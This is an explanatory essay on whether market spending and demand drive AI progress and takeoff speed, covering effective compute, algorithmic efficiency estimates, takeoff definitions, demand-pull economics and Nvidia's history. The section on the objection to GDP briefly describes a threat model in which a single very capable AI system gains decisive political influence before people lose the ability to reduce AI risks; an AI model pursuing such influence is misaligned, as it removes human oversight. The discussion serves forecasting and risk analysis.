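# Whether market investment and consumer demand drive AI progress, and what that means for takeoff speed

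## What the argument says and what takeoff speed means

The most capable AI systems are expensive to build and run. Their developers pay for specialised chips, data centres, electricity and researchers to find better methods. One explanation of AI progress is that demand for digital products funds this spending. Companies compete to sell these products to people and firms, and money from customers, or from investors who expect customers, pays for the next advance. Economists call the general idea demand-pull, which holds that expected sales determine where invention happens and how fast.

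If that explanation is right, it bears on a long-running dispute about takeoff, the transition from AI of modest economic importance to AI that does nearly all the cognitive work people now do. Takeoff speed is how fast that transition happens. Estimates range from under a year to several decades, partly because people disagree about what will happen and partly because they measure different periods.

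### The premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The capability of AI depends on inputs that money buys, above all computing power and research.
2. Markets supply most of that money, as sales or as investment in the hope of sales.
3. When computing gets cheaper, buyers spend more on it in total.
4. Spending responds to capability: better AI earns or promises more revenue, and so attracts more investment.
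5. Therefore the pace of takeoff depends on how markets respond as AI improves.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the industry's version of the argument in his essay *Three Observations* (2025). He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one step of improvement takes ten times the resources, the next takes a hundred times the original amount, and the one after that a thousand. A developer who wants steady improvement therefore needs a budget that keeps multiplying, unless something else reduces the resources each step needs. Altman argues that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. He runs a company that depends on that investment, so the essay is better evidence of how the industry reasons than of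 whether its reasoning is correct.

Premise 3 says that total spending on AI rises, which is a stronger claim than that use rises. Altman observes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year and that lower prices lead to much more use. But after a tenfold fall in price, customers have to buy more than ten times as much before their total bill goes up. By his figures, the price of a token, the word or piece of a word by which AI companies charge for their service, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, so use would have had to grow more than about 150-fold for spending to rise. *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that spending should keep rising if AI goes on to automate much human labour, but should decline if the technology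 stalls near the level of a good chatbot and the market for chatbots fills up.

According to premises 1 and 2, funding sets the pace of AI progress. According to premises 3 and 4, funding depends on what AI can do and what it costs. Together, the premises describe an investment loop in which better AI attracts the funding for further improvements. A critic could dispute several of these premises. For example, someone who thinks a few clever ideas matter more than chips will reject premise 1, and someone who expects governments to take over the funding will reject premise 2.

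### What the money buys

In AI, "compute" means computing power and the chips, data centres and electricity that provide it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes it as a leading laboratory's main input, and cites an estimate that the compute used to train new machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

Training makes a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its outputs match the training data well. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A company pays for training before the model has earned anything, while the cost of inference rises with each request. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) estimated that comparable amounts of compute go to each. Inference can also contribute to AI progress. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models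 AI systems that do AI research. The compute that matters in that model is inference compute, because an automated researcher is a trained model being run.

Developers also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means they need less computation to reach the same level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency in language model pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, improves by roughly a factor of three each year, but warns that this estimate is very uncertain. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

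Effective compute combines the chips with the cleverness. It is the computation a developer uses, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Tom Davidson, in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks it into parts for the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of the algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

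Suppose that in one year a company doubles its spending on its largest run, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation as before, and better algorithms make each operation as useful as three were before. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.3 × 3 = 7.8. Only the factor of 2 comes from spending more on the run itself. Spending also contributes indirectly to the other two factors, through the salaries of chip engineers and algorithm researchers, but it is harder to say how much. Tadepalli also uses "effective compute" for inference, where it means the amount of research work that a fixed stock of chips can supply.

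Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Companies pay for these early and hope to earn the money back over years, so the spending can run far ahead of sales. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that, if trends at the time continued, the computing clusters for training leading models would cost over $100 billion by 2030. It also calculated that developers' revenues would match that sum if they kept growing at their recent rate.

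Much of the evidence on those revenues comes as a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A fast-growing firm's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. For example, if a company's monthly revenue climbs evenly from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, its run rate in December is $24 billion, but it booked about $18 billion over the year.

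### How to measure takeoff

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. The argument about markets mostly concerns an earlier period, when AI already generates a lot of revenue but cannot yet do everything a person can.

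In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses only economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas world output now takes around twenty years to double. A slow takeoff by this test would still be faster than any growth in economic history, but there would be some years of extraordinary growth before output first doubled in a single year.

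Failing the test would be rare by historical standards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, checked it against estimates of past world output in work for the research group AI Impacts. He looked for periods in which output doubled even though it had never before doubled within a period four times as long. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. There is little evidence for the second case because records from that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify.

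Davidson instead measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them.

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, and turning the wrench does not.
- The percentages weight each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.
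- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from reworking their routines around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" demands more than "perform". There must be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson concedes that the 20 per cent starting point is fairly arbitrary. One success, such as self-driving vehicles, could be enough to reach a 5 per cent threshold, and by 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world. At 20 per cent the stakes are large but not yet overwhelming. World output was about $100 trillion a year when he wrote, and roughly half of it went to labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth around $10 trillion. The weakness of the measure is that it comes from a model rather than from published statistics. The model's median estimate was about three years.

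Other forecasters measure takeoff between different endpoints, so their estimates are not directly comparable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that the AI Futures Project measures takeoff from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and estimates that this would take 1.5 years at full speed. That is half of Davidson's figure, which covers a different interval.

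These definitions reflect a distinction in Davidson's fuller *Takeoff speeds report* between capability takeoff and impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI systems come to match and surpass human abilities, and impact takeoff is how quickly their effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. Christiano's test concerns impact. Davidson's 20-to-100 measure concerns capability, because it counts what firms could automate whether or not they have done so, but it is partly economic because the automation must be profitable.

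A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. Regulation or safety worries could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Deployment delays could also shrink as systems improve, so that capability builds slowly but its impact comes quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put a deployment stage between when a capability exists and when it affects society. Precedents for the length of this delay vary enormously. Productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs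 until 2045 may both be right.

### One takeoff, fast and slow

The same takeoff can be fast by Davidson's measure and slow by Christiano's. Suppose that AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks on 1 January 2030 and all of them on 1 January 2032. Takeoff then lasts two years by Davidson's measure, which is fast. Suppose also that licensing rules keep AI out of medicine, law and finance for a long time, and that the world has too few factories, power stations and robots to make full use of AI's cognitive work. World output grows by 5 per cent a year until 2036, then by 20 per cent a year for four years, which slightly more than doubles it. Because this four-year doubling ends before output first doubles within a single year, in 2043, takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

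The opposite mismatch is also possible, as a short essay called *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. It splits the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part begins at 0.06 per cent of output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3 per cent, total output rises by about 77 per cent in five years, so it has not yet doubled over any interval. In the sixth year alone it more than doubles. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

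### The objection to GDP

At the start of 2032 in the invented case, machines can do all cognitive work, but the growth figures look fairly ordinary. Kokotajlo objects to GDP as a yardstick because of gaps like this one. He argues that the most important moment is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Rising capability would cause both faster growth and this loss of control, each after a delay, and he sees no good reason to expect the delays to match. Speeding up the whole world economy means designing products, building plants and displacing established firms, but gaining decisive political influence might take only one very able system, even one far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.

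As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo notes that by 1700 European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, well before the steep rise in world output. Critics answered that growth in Europe was already fast by earlier standards. He granted that the example supported him less than he had thought, but his logical point does not depend on it.

Davidson accepts much of this. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do, and he prioritises capability measures while still reporting GDP. The gap between capabilities and output could be wide. In his growth model, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology are held fixed.

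The objection is a strong reason not to use GDP to estimate when AI will become dangerous. It is a weaker reason not to watch the economy when the subject is money, because sales depend on AI that people use, although a capability still in the laboratory may attract investors. Kokotajlo himself considers the share prices of AI companies a significantly better gauge than world output, though still not a great one.

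### Two separate questions

Even if markets fund AI progress, that does not settle whether their funding makes takeoff faster or slower. If customers and investors paid for every chip and every researcher, their spending might grow year by year in step with what AI can do, or it might stay low while the returns look doubtful and then jump once they look certain. Premises 1 to 4 are compatible with both. Takeoff speed would also remain an open question if markets did not fund progress, since a government programme could advance slowly or quickly. Altman's prediction is about whether investment will continue, whereas Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff is about the systems people will build along the way, which he expects to be weaker but still valuable.

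## How much of AI progress is bought with spending

Premise 1 is that money buys the inputs on which AI capability depends. Davidson's formula for effective compute offers a way to test this, because it treats spending, computation per dollar, and algorithm quality as separate factors. Given the growth rate of each factor, one can calculate how fast effective compute would grow if spending stayed flat.

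The factors are easier to compare in doublings, because doublings can be added. If one factor grows eightfold in a year and another twofold, their product grows sixteenfold. That is four doublings, three from the first factor and one from the second.

### Training compute and its cost

The 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of industry statistics, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Training costs are rising 3.5x a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, after inflation. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found similar growth in compute, of 4x to 5x a year, from 2010 to May 2024.

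These rates are roughly consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. That deserves only modest weight, because the rates cover different years and chips improve unevenly. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. When performance per dollar is flat, almost all growth in compute has to come from higher spending.

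A developer can enlarge a training run by using faster chips, using more of them, or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 chip speed has contributed 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of the run 1.53x. Chip speed is a different measure from performance per dollar, though the two figures are similar. A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much doesn't increase the compute a dollar buys. Using more chips or running them for longer almost always costs more. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending and some to better hardware.

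An older and more detailed study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), found slower growth in costs. Using data up to the end of 2023, it estimated that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0x to 3.1x). Compute was growing 4x to 5x a year over much of that period. Cheaper computation explains only part of the gap. The study assumed that performance per dollar improved by about 1.4x a year, which together with 2.4x growth in cost gives compute growth of only about 3.4x a year.

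Several things can account for the rest:

- The 1.4x refers to arithmetic at one level of precision. Developers also gained by switching to less precise number formats, which chips process faster.
- Google makes its own chips and so avoids the mark-up that other developers pay. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's chips, cost growth rose to 2.9x a year, and 2.9 × 1.4 is about 4.
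- Chips lose value as they age. Google's Gemini Ultra took more compute than GPT-4 but cost less by this method, about $30 million against $40 million, partly because its chips had been on the market for two years.

"Cost" can also mean either the amortised cost of a training run or the purchase price of the chips. The $40 million for GPT-4 is the amortised cost, which covers electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. Buying those chips outright cost about $800 million. A company that runs the same chips for twice as long gets twice the computation without buying more, so spending on chips can grow more slowly than compute. The amortised cost fits Davidson's formula better, but the purchase price matters more to whoever has to raise the capital.

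### An illustration

If, in round numbers close to these estimates, training compute grows 5x a year and a dollar buys 1.4x as much computation each year, then spending must grow by 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6x a year. Higher spending then accounts for about four fifths of the doublings in compute, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15x a year.

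If the developer instead spends the same amount every year, only the other two factors grow, and effective compute rises 1.4 × 3 = 4.2x a year. That is 2.1 doublings a year, compared with 3.9 when growth is 15x. The pace therefore falls to a little over half, and an advance that took one year takes almost two. After three years, effective compute has grown about 74-fold instead of about 3,400-fold.

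The developer in this example has a frozen budget but still pays for a large training run every year, and without that spending there would be no new models. The calculation is about how much progress depends on *growing* spending, which the investment loop is supposed to supply.

It also assumes that the other two factors would have grown just as fast if spending had stayed flat. They might have grown more slowly, because spending contributes to them indirectly. The three growth rates also do not show the direction of causation. Developers may have built better models because they spent more, or been able to spend more because their models were better.

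### How fast algorithms improve

The 3x for algorithms is the weakest number in the illustration. It is the central estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which examined pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher, and they differ from one another.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

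C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is the compute that went into training it. The slope k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, because a developer trains a whole family with much the same algorithms and data. They averaged three generations of Meta's Llama models and got k = 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability with e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, less compute each year.

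The uncertainty is very large. The three families contain only twelve models in total. The first two suggest gains of 4x or 5x a year and the third suggests 20x, while the full range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

In the same study, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the combined scale, and Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units with training compute held fixed. That is slightly more than half, close to the even split that Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes. But Ho and colleagues' range for the algorithmic part is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total.

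A much higher figure comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a given capability level has shrunk. The median rate across levels is 16x a year, and the weighted average is about 60x. The paper's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

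Individual models can distort this method's results. At one capability level, the trend begins with xAI's Grok 3, and a model that had probably needed far less compute came out about a week later, though algorithms had not improved that much in a week. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model explained the whole result, but rerunning the analysis in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* without them lowered the weighted average only to 44x and left the median at 16x.

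The larger difficulty is that MIRI measured catch-up. Reproducing an existing capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the compute, but only after somebody had paid to train the original. The catch-up rate is useful for estimating how quickly capabilities spread to developers with less money, but it should not be used to calculate how fast the frontier advances.

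Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10x a year for all stages of training combined, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, and describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". The table repeats the illustration with different rates for algorithms, while compute still grows 5x a year and computation per dollar 1.4x.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Source of the rate | Growth in effective compute | Growth with spending frozen | Spending's share of the doublings |
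|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | Epoch AI, low end | 10x | 2.8x | 55% |
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 15x | 4.2x | 47% |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 30x | 8.4x | 37% |
| 10x | Epoch AI, best guess | 50x | 14x | 33% |
| 50x | Epoch AI, high end | 250x | 70x | 23% |

By this accounting, rising spending on training runs contributes between a quarter and a half of the growth in effective compute.

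*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives compute a much bigger role. It analyses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effect of training compute on a broad knowledge test from the effects of shared algorithmic progress, each developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. For the best-scoring models, compute accounted for 77 per cent of performance at the start of the period and 88 per cent at the end. Algorithms mattered more at lower scores. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold.

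The disagreement with the table is smaller than it looks. Mertens and colleagues found that shared algorithmic progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3x a year, in line with older estimates. Compute dominates their results because the top-scoring models in their data used nearly 5,000 times as much of it at the end as at the start. Two years of growth at 5x a year would give only a 25-fold increase. With that increase and the same algorithmic gain, compute would have accounted for about three fifths of the combined doublings.

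### Algorithms that need large computers

Multiplying the three factors assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. If some improvements help only in large training runs, freezing the budget would slow algorithmic progress too, and the right-hand column of the table would understate how much progress depends on spending.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption, starting from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Even with published estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total stayed below a hundredfold.

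Gundlach and colleagues next compared two designs at several sizes: the transformer, which today's language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target to needing 29 times less to reach a harder one. By extending that trend to the compute that notable models typically used by 2023, they could account for an efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold. Measured in doublings, 88 per cent of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. For someone still training tiny models, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than hardware did.

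If this is right, part of the progress attributed to algorithms in the split is a return on bigger training runs. Researchers had to invent the transformer, but developers got most of the benefit by spending more on training it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) traces the problem to measuring algorithmic progress as a residual, the gain in capability left over after accounting for compute. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain. A residual cannot separate an idea that works at any scale from one that works only with more compute. In the extreme case the paper considers, better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough training compute to exploit them.

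The evidence for this is only suggestive. The experiments used very small models, and as Epoch AI points out, the conclusion rests on extending their trend across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in data on published models and judged it negligible. Controlled experiments isolate a cause better than a survey of models that differ in many ways, so the newer result deserves more weight on the transformer itself. It is weaker evidence about progress since 2023, much of which may have come from better training data and from reasoning methods that the experiments did not cover.

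### GPT-5 and spending outside the final run

OpenAI's GPT-5 looks like a counterexample to premise 1. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Yet GPT-5 was the better model, scoring 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That gap equals about one year's progress at the frontier.

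The explanation is post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers refine a model for particular kinds of task. Most language models used to get about a hundred times more pre-training than post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found they could get much more out of post-training by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut pre-training roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and get the same result without spending more on post-training.

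In the three-factor split, this appears as a fall in spending and a large improvement in algorithms, but OpenAI's total spending was rising. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A model's final training run is a small part of such a budget. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

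Experiments are expensive partly because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, including GPT-4, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions on data. A split that counts only spending on the final training run omits the cost of experiments, staff and data, so it makes progress look less dependent on money than it is.

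OpenAI faced constraints besides money when it developed GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, that were already ahead in coding, and didn't have time to run the experiments and gather the specialised data needed to post-train a model as large as GPT-4.5. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the extra billions, since some of it may have come from a good idea that would have worked on the previous year's budget.

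GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew 5x a year over that period, but often didn't produce the best models. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Developers had been able to save compute because post-training was such a small part of the total, but they were scaling it up very quickly. Once post-training takes up most of a training budget, tripling it costs nearly as much as tripling the whole budget.

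## Whether demand for digital products produced the technology AI runs on

AI had few customers until the 2010s. If markets supplied most of the money behind it, as premise 2 requires, the money came from sales of other things, such as computers, games, phones and advertising. Those sales would have paid for technology that AI developers later repurposed. Economists have argued since the 1960s over whether invention follows sales.

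### Demand-pull and technology-push

The rival theory to demand-pull is technology-push, which Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, describe as the view that organisations innovate in response to shifts in technology. On this view, discoveries come before products. Because basic science seldom earns much for whoever does it, technology-push usually gives public funding a larger role than demand-pull does.

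Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for demand-pull in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). Scherer sets out its two premises in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982). The first is that many people are able to invent, and they turn to whatever problems pay. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because an invention earns more there and partly because more people run into the problems that need solving.

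Schmookler tested this on patents for production equipment in up to 23 American industries. Inventors took out patents on equipment each industry could use roughly in proportion to how much that industry invested. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents between industries. When he instead sorted patents by the industry that produced them, that industry's sales accounted for only about 43 per cent. He attributed this to firms in fields such as electronics and chemicals having more knowledge to draw on. They invented more for each dollar of sales, and much of what they invented was for other industries to use.

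Scherer repeated the test on patents that 443 large companies received in 1976 and 1977, covering 245 categories of manufacturing. Investment accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in equipment patents, while measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in patents on industrial materials. Demand still had an effect, but a weaker one than Schmookler had found.

Neither test settles which way the influence runs, since an industry may invest heavily because somebody has just invented machines worth buying.

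Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, criticized a group of later studies that had concluded from the histories of individual firms that demand is the dominant influence on innovation. They found that most of these studies defined demand so broadly that it included other influences. A reader's summary of the paper on AcaWiki lists further faults, including the omission of basic research and the selection of cases by their outcome. A researcher who looks only at products that sold will find that every one of them met a demand, but will not learn why those products became possible and others did not. Mowery and Rosenberg thought demand was necessary but not sufficient, and objected to studying it alone.

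### What ageing Americans showed about market size

To find the effect of demand, a researcher needs a market that grows for reasons unrelated to invention. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population, which drug companies did not cause. As the baby boomers moved into middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and the market for drugs that young people take shrank.

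They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and calculated a potential market for each:

potential market = the sum, over all age groups, of (share of income the group spends on the drug category × the group's total income)

The spending shares come from household surveys in 1996 to 1998, and Acemoglu and Linn held them fixed from 1970 to 2000. Only the incomes of the age groups change over time, so a new heart drug cannot enlarge the measured market for heart drugs, even if it sells well. They then compared changes in each potential market with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved in that category.

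A 1 per cent larger potential market was associated with about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. The response was similar for drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, which are a better sign of real novelty. The 4 per cent figure is less surprising given other data, which suggested that actual sales also grew by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the potential market. New drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual sales.

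The estimate changed little when Acemoglu and Linn controlled for federal research funding in each category, or for the years of life lost to the relevant diseases. When they allowed each broad class of drugs its own trend over time, the effect was about as large but no longer statistically significant. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, later estimated a much smaller response, about 0.25 per cent more new drugs for a 1 per cent larger market.

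The effect also seems weaker at earlier stages of research. Companies usually file drug patents years before a drug is approved, and Acemoglu and Linn found no significant link between these patents and the size of the American market, though they did find one with the combined market of the rich countries. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare Part D extended drug coverage for older Americans.

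The general finding applies to computing better than the number does. When the market for a known kind of product grows, companies develop more products of that kind, so it is credible that millions of people playing video games drew engineers into graphics chips. But Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories with one another and removed the effect of anything that raised or lowered approvals in all of them at once. Their result therefore shows that market size shifts research from one product to another, but is much weaker evidence that a larger total market produces more invention overall. Drug companies also knew which diseases middle-aged people get and could plan for them 10 to 20 years ahead, whereas nobody in 1995 could have made a similar forecast of demand for chips to train neural networks.

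### The rising price of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This trend has made computing cheap enough for modern AI, and it seems to have depended on continued spending. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

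In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated how many researchers the chip industry's research budgets could have employed. They added up the budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided by the wages of highly educated workers. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35 per cent a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 18.

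The factor depends on which budgets count. Large companies such as IBM and Samsung did research on many things besides denser chips, and different ways of allowing for this give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold. For Intel alone the increase was 347-fold, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending.

If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level while research productivity fell as it did, density would have been growing at about 2 per cent a year by 2014, doubling every 36 years instead of every two. That estimate is probably too low. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity fell so fast because the industry did so much research that it used up the easier improvements. With less research, those improvements would have lasted longer, but progress would still have been far slower than it was.

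Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary, objects to describing this as ideas getting harder to find. By its count, chips had already become tens of millions of times denser, so a further doubling was a far larger achievement than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but somebody still had to pay for 18 times as much research, and the budgets in the calculation belonged to companies that made their money selling chips and the machines to make them.

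### Video games and the graphics chip

A video game recalculates the colour of every point on the screen dozens of times a second. The calculations for different points are similar and mostly independent, so a chip can do many of them at once. Nvidia, founded in 1993, sold chips that worked this way to people who played PC games. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which also breaks down into many similar calculations.

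At first, scientists who wanted to use graphics chips for other calculations had to express them as drawing tasks. Nvidia removed that obstacle with CUDA, a system for writing general-purpose programs for its chips, which it announced in 2006 and released in 2007. University researchers were soon using graphics chips to train neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Training took about a week on two Nvidia gaming cards, which had launched at around $500 each. In that year's ImageNet competition, AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years, most image-recognition researchers had switched to neural networks.

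For years after AlexNet, games still brought in most of Nvidia's money.

| Nvidia's financial year | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| to January 2016 | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| to January 2022 | about $12.4 billion | about $10.6 billion |
| to January 2023 | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion |
| to January 2025 | about $11.3 billion | about $115 billion |
| to January 2026 | $16.0 billion | $193.7 billion |

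The figures for the year to January 2023 come from Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Revenue for Q4 2023 Hits $6.05B, Beating Estimates*, and those for the year to January 2026 come from The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The figures for the years to January 2022 and January 2025 are calculated from the growth rates in those articles. Gaming revenue somewhat overstates what players spent, because people also bought graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Crushes Earnings With Monster Data Center Gains* notes.

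NVIDIA's annual revenue from data centres first exceeded its revenue from games in the year to January 2023, more than a decade after AlexNet. Quarterly data-centre revenue then rose from $3.6 billion to $18.4 billion in the year to January 2024, according to NVIDIA (2024). In the quarter to October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of NVIDIA's $115.8 billion in revenue, so games now pay for very little of the company's research.

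CUDA is harder for demand-pull to explain than the chips are. Sales to gamers helped to pay for it, but few gamers had any use for it. Nvidia added it years before there was much of a market, hoping to sell to scientists, engineers and financial firms. This loosely fits demand-pull, which is about expected sales, but the customers Nvidia expected were not the ones who eventually made CUDA so valuable. If "demand" includes any market a company hopes for, even one that turns out to matter little, it can explain almost any commercial invention, which was Mowery and Rosenberg's complaint.

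### Advertising and the corporate laboratories

Google hired AlexNet's three creators in 2013 by buying their start-up, and bought the London laboratory DeepMind the next year. Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI laboratory at the end of 2013. Advertising supplied most of the money. In 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer, advertising brought in about 86 per cent of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about 98 per cent of Facebook's.

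Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over the internet. Its profits helped fund AI later, and mostly outside Google, whose cloud division did not make a profit until 2023. They mattered more at Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

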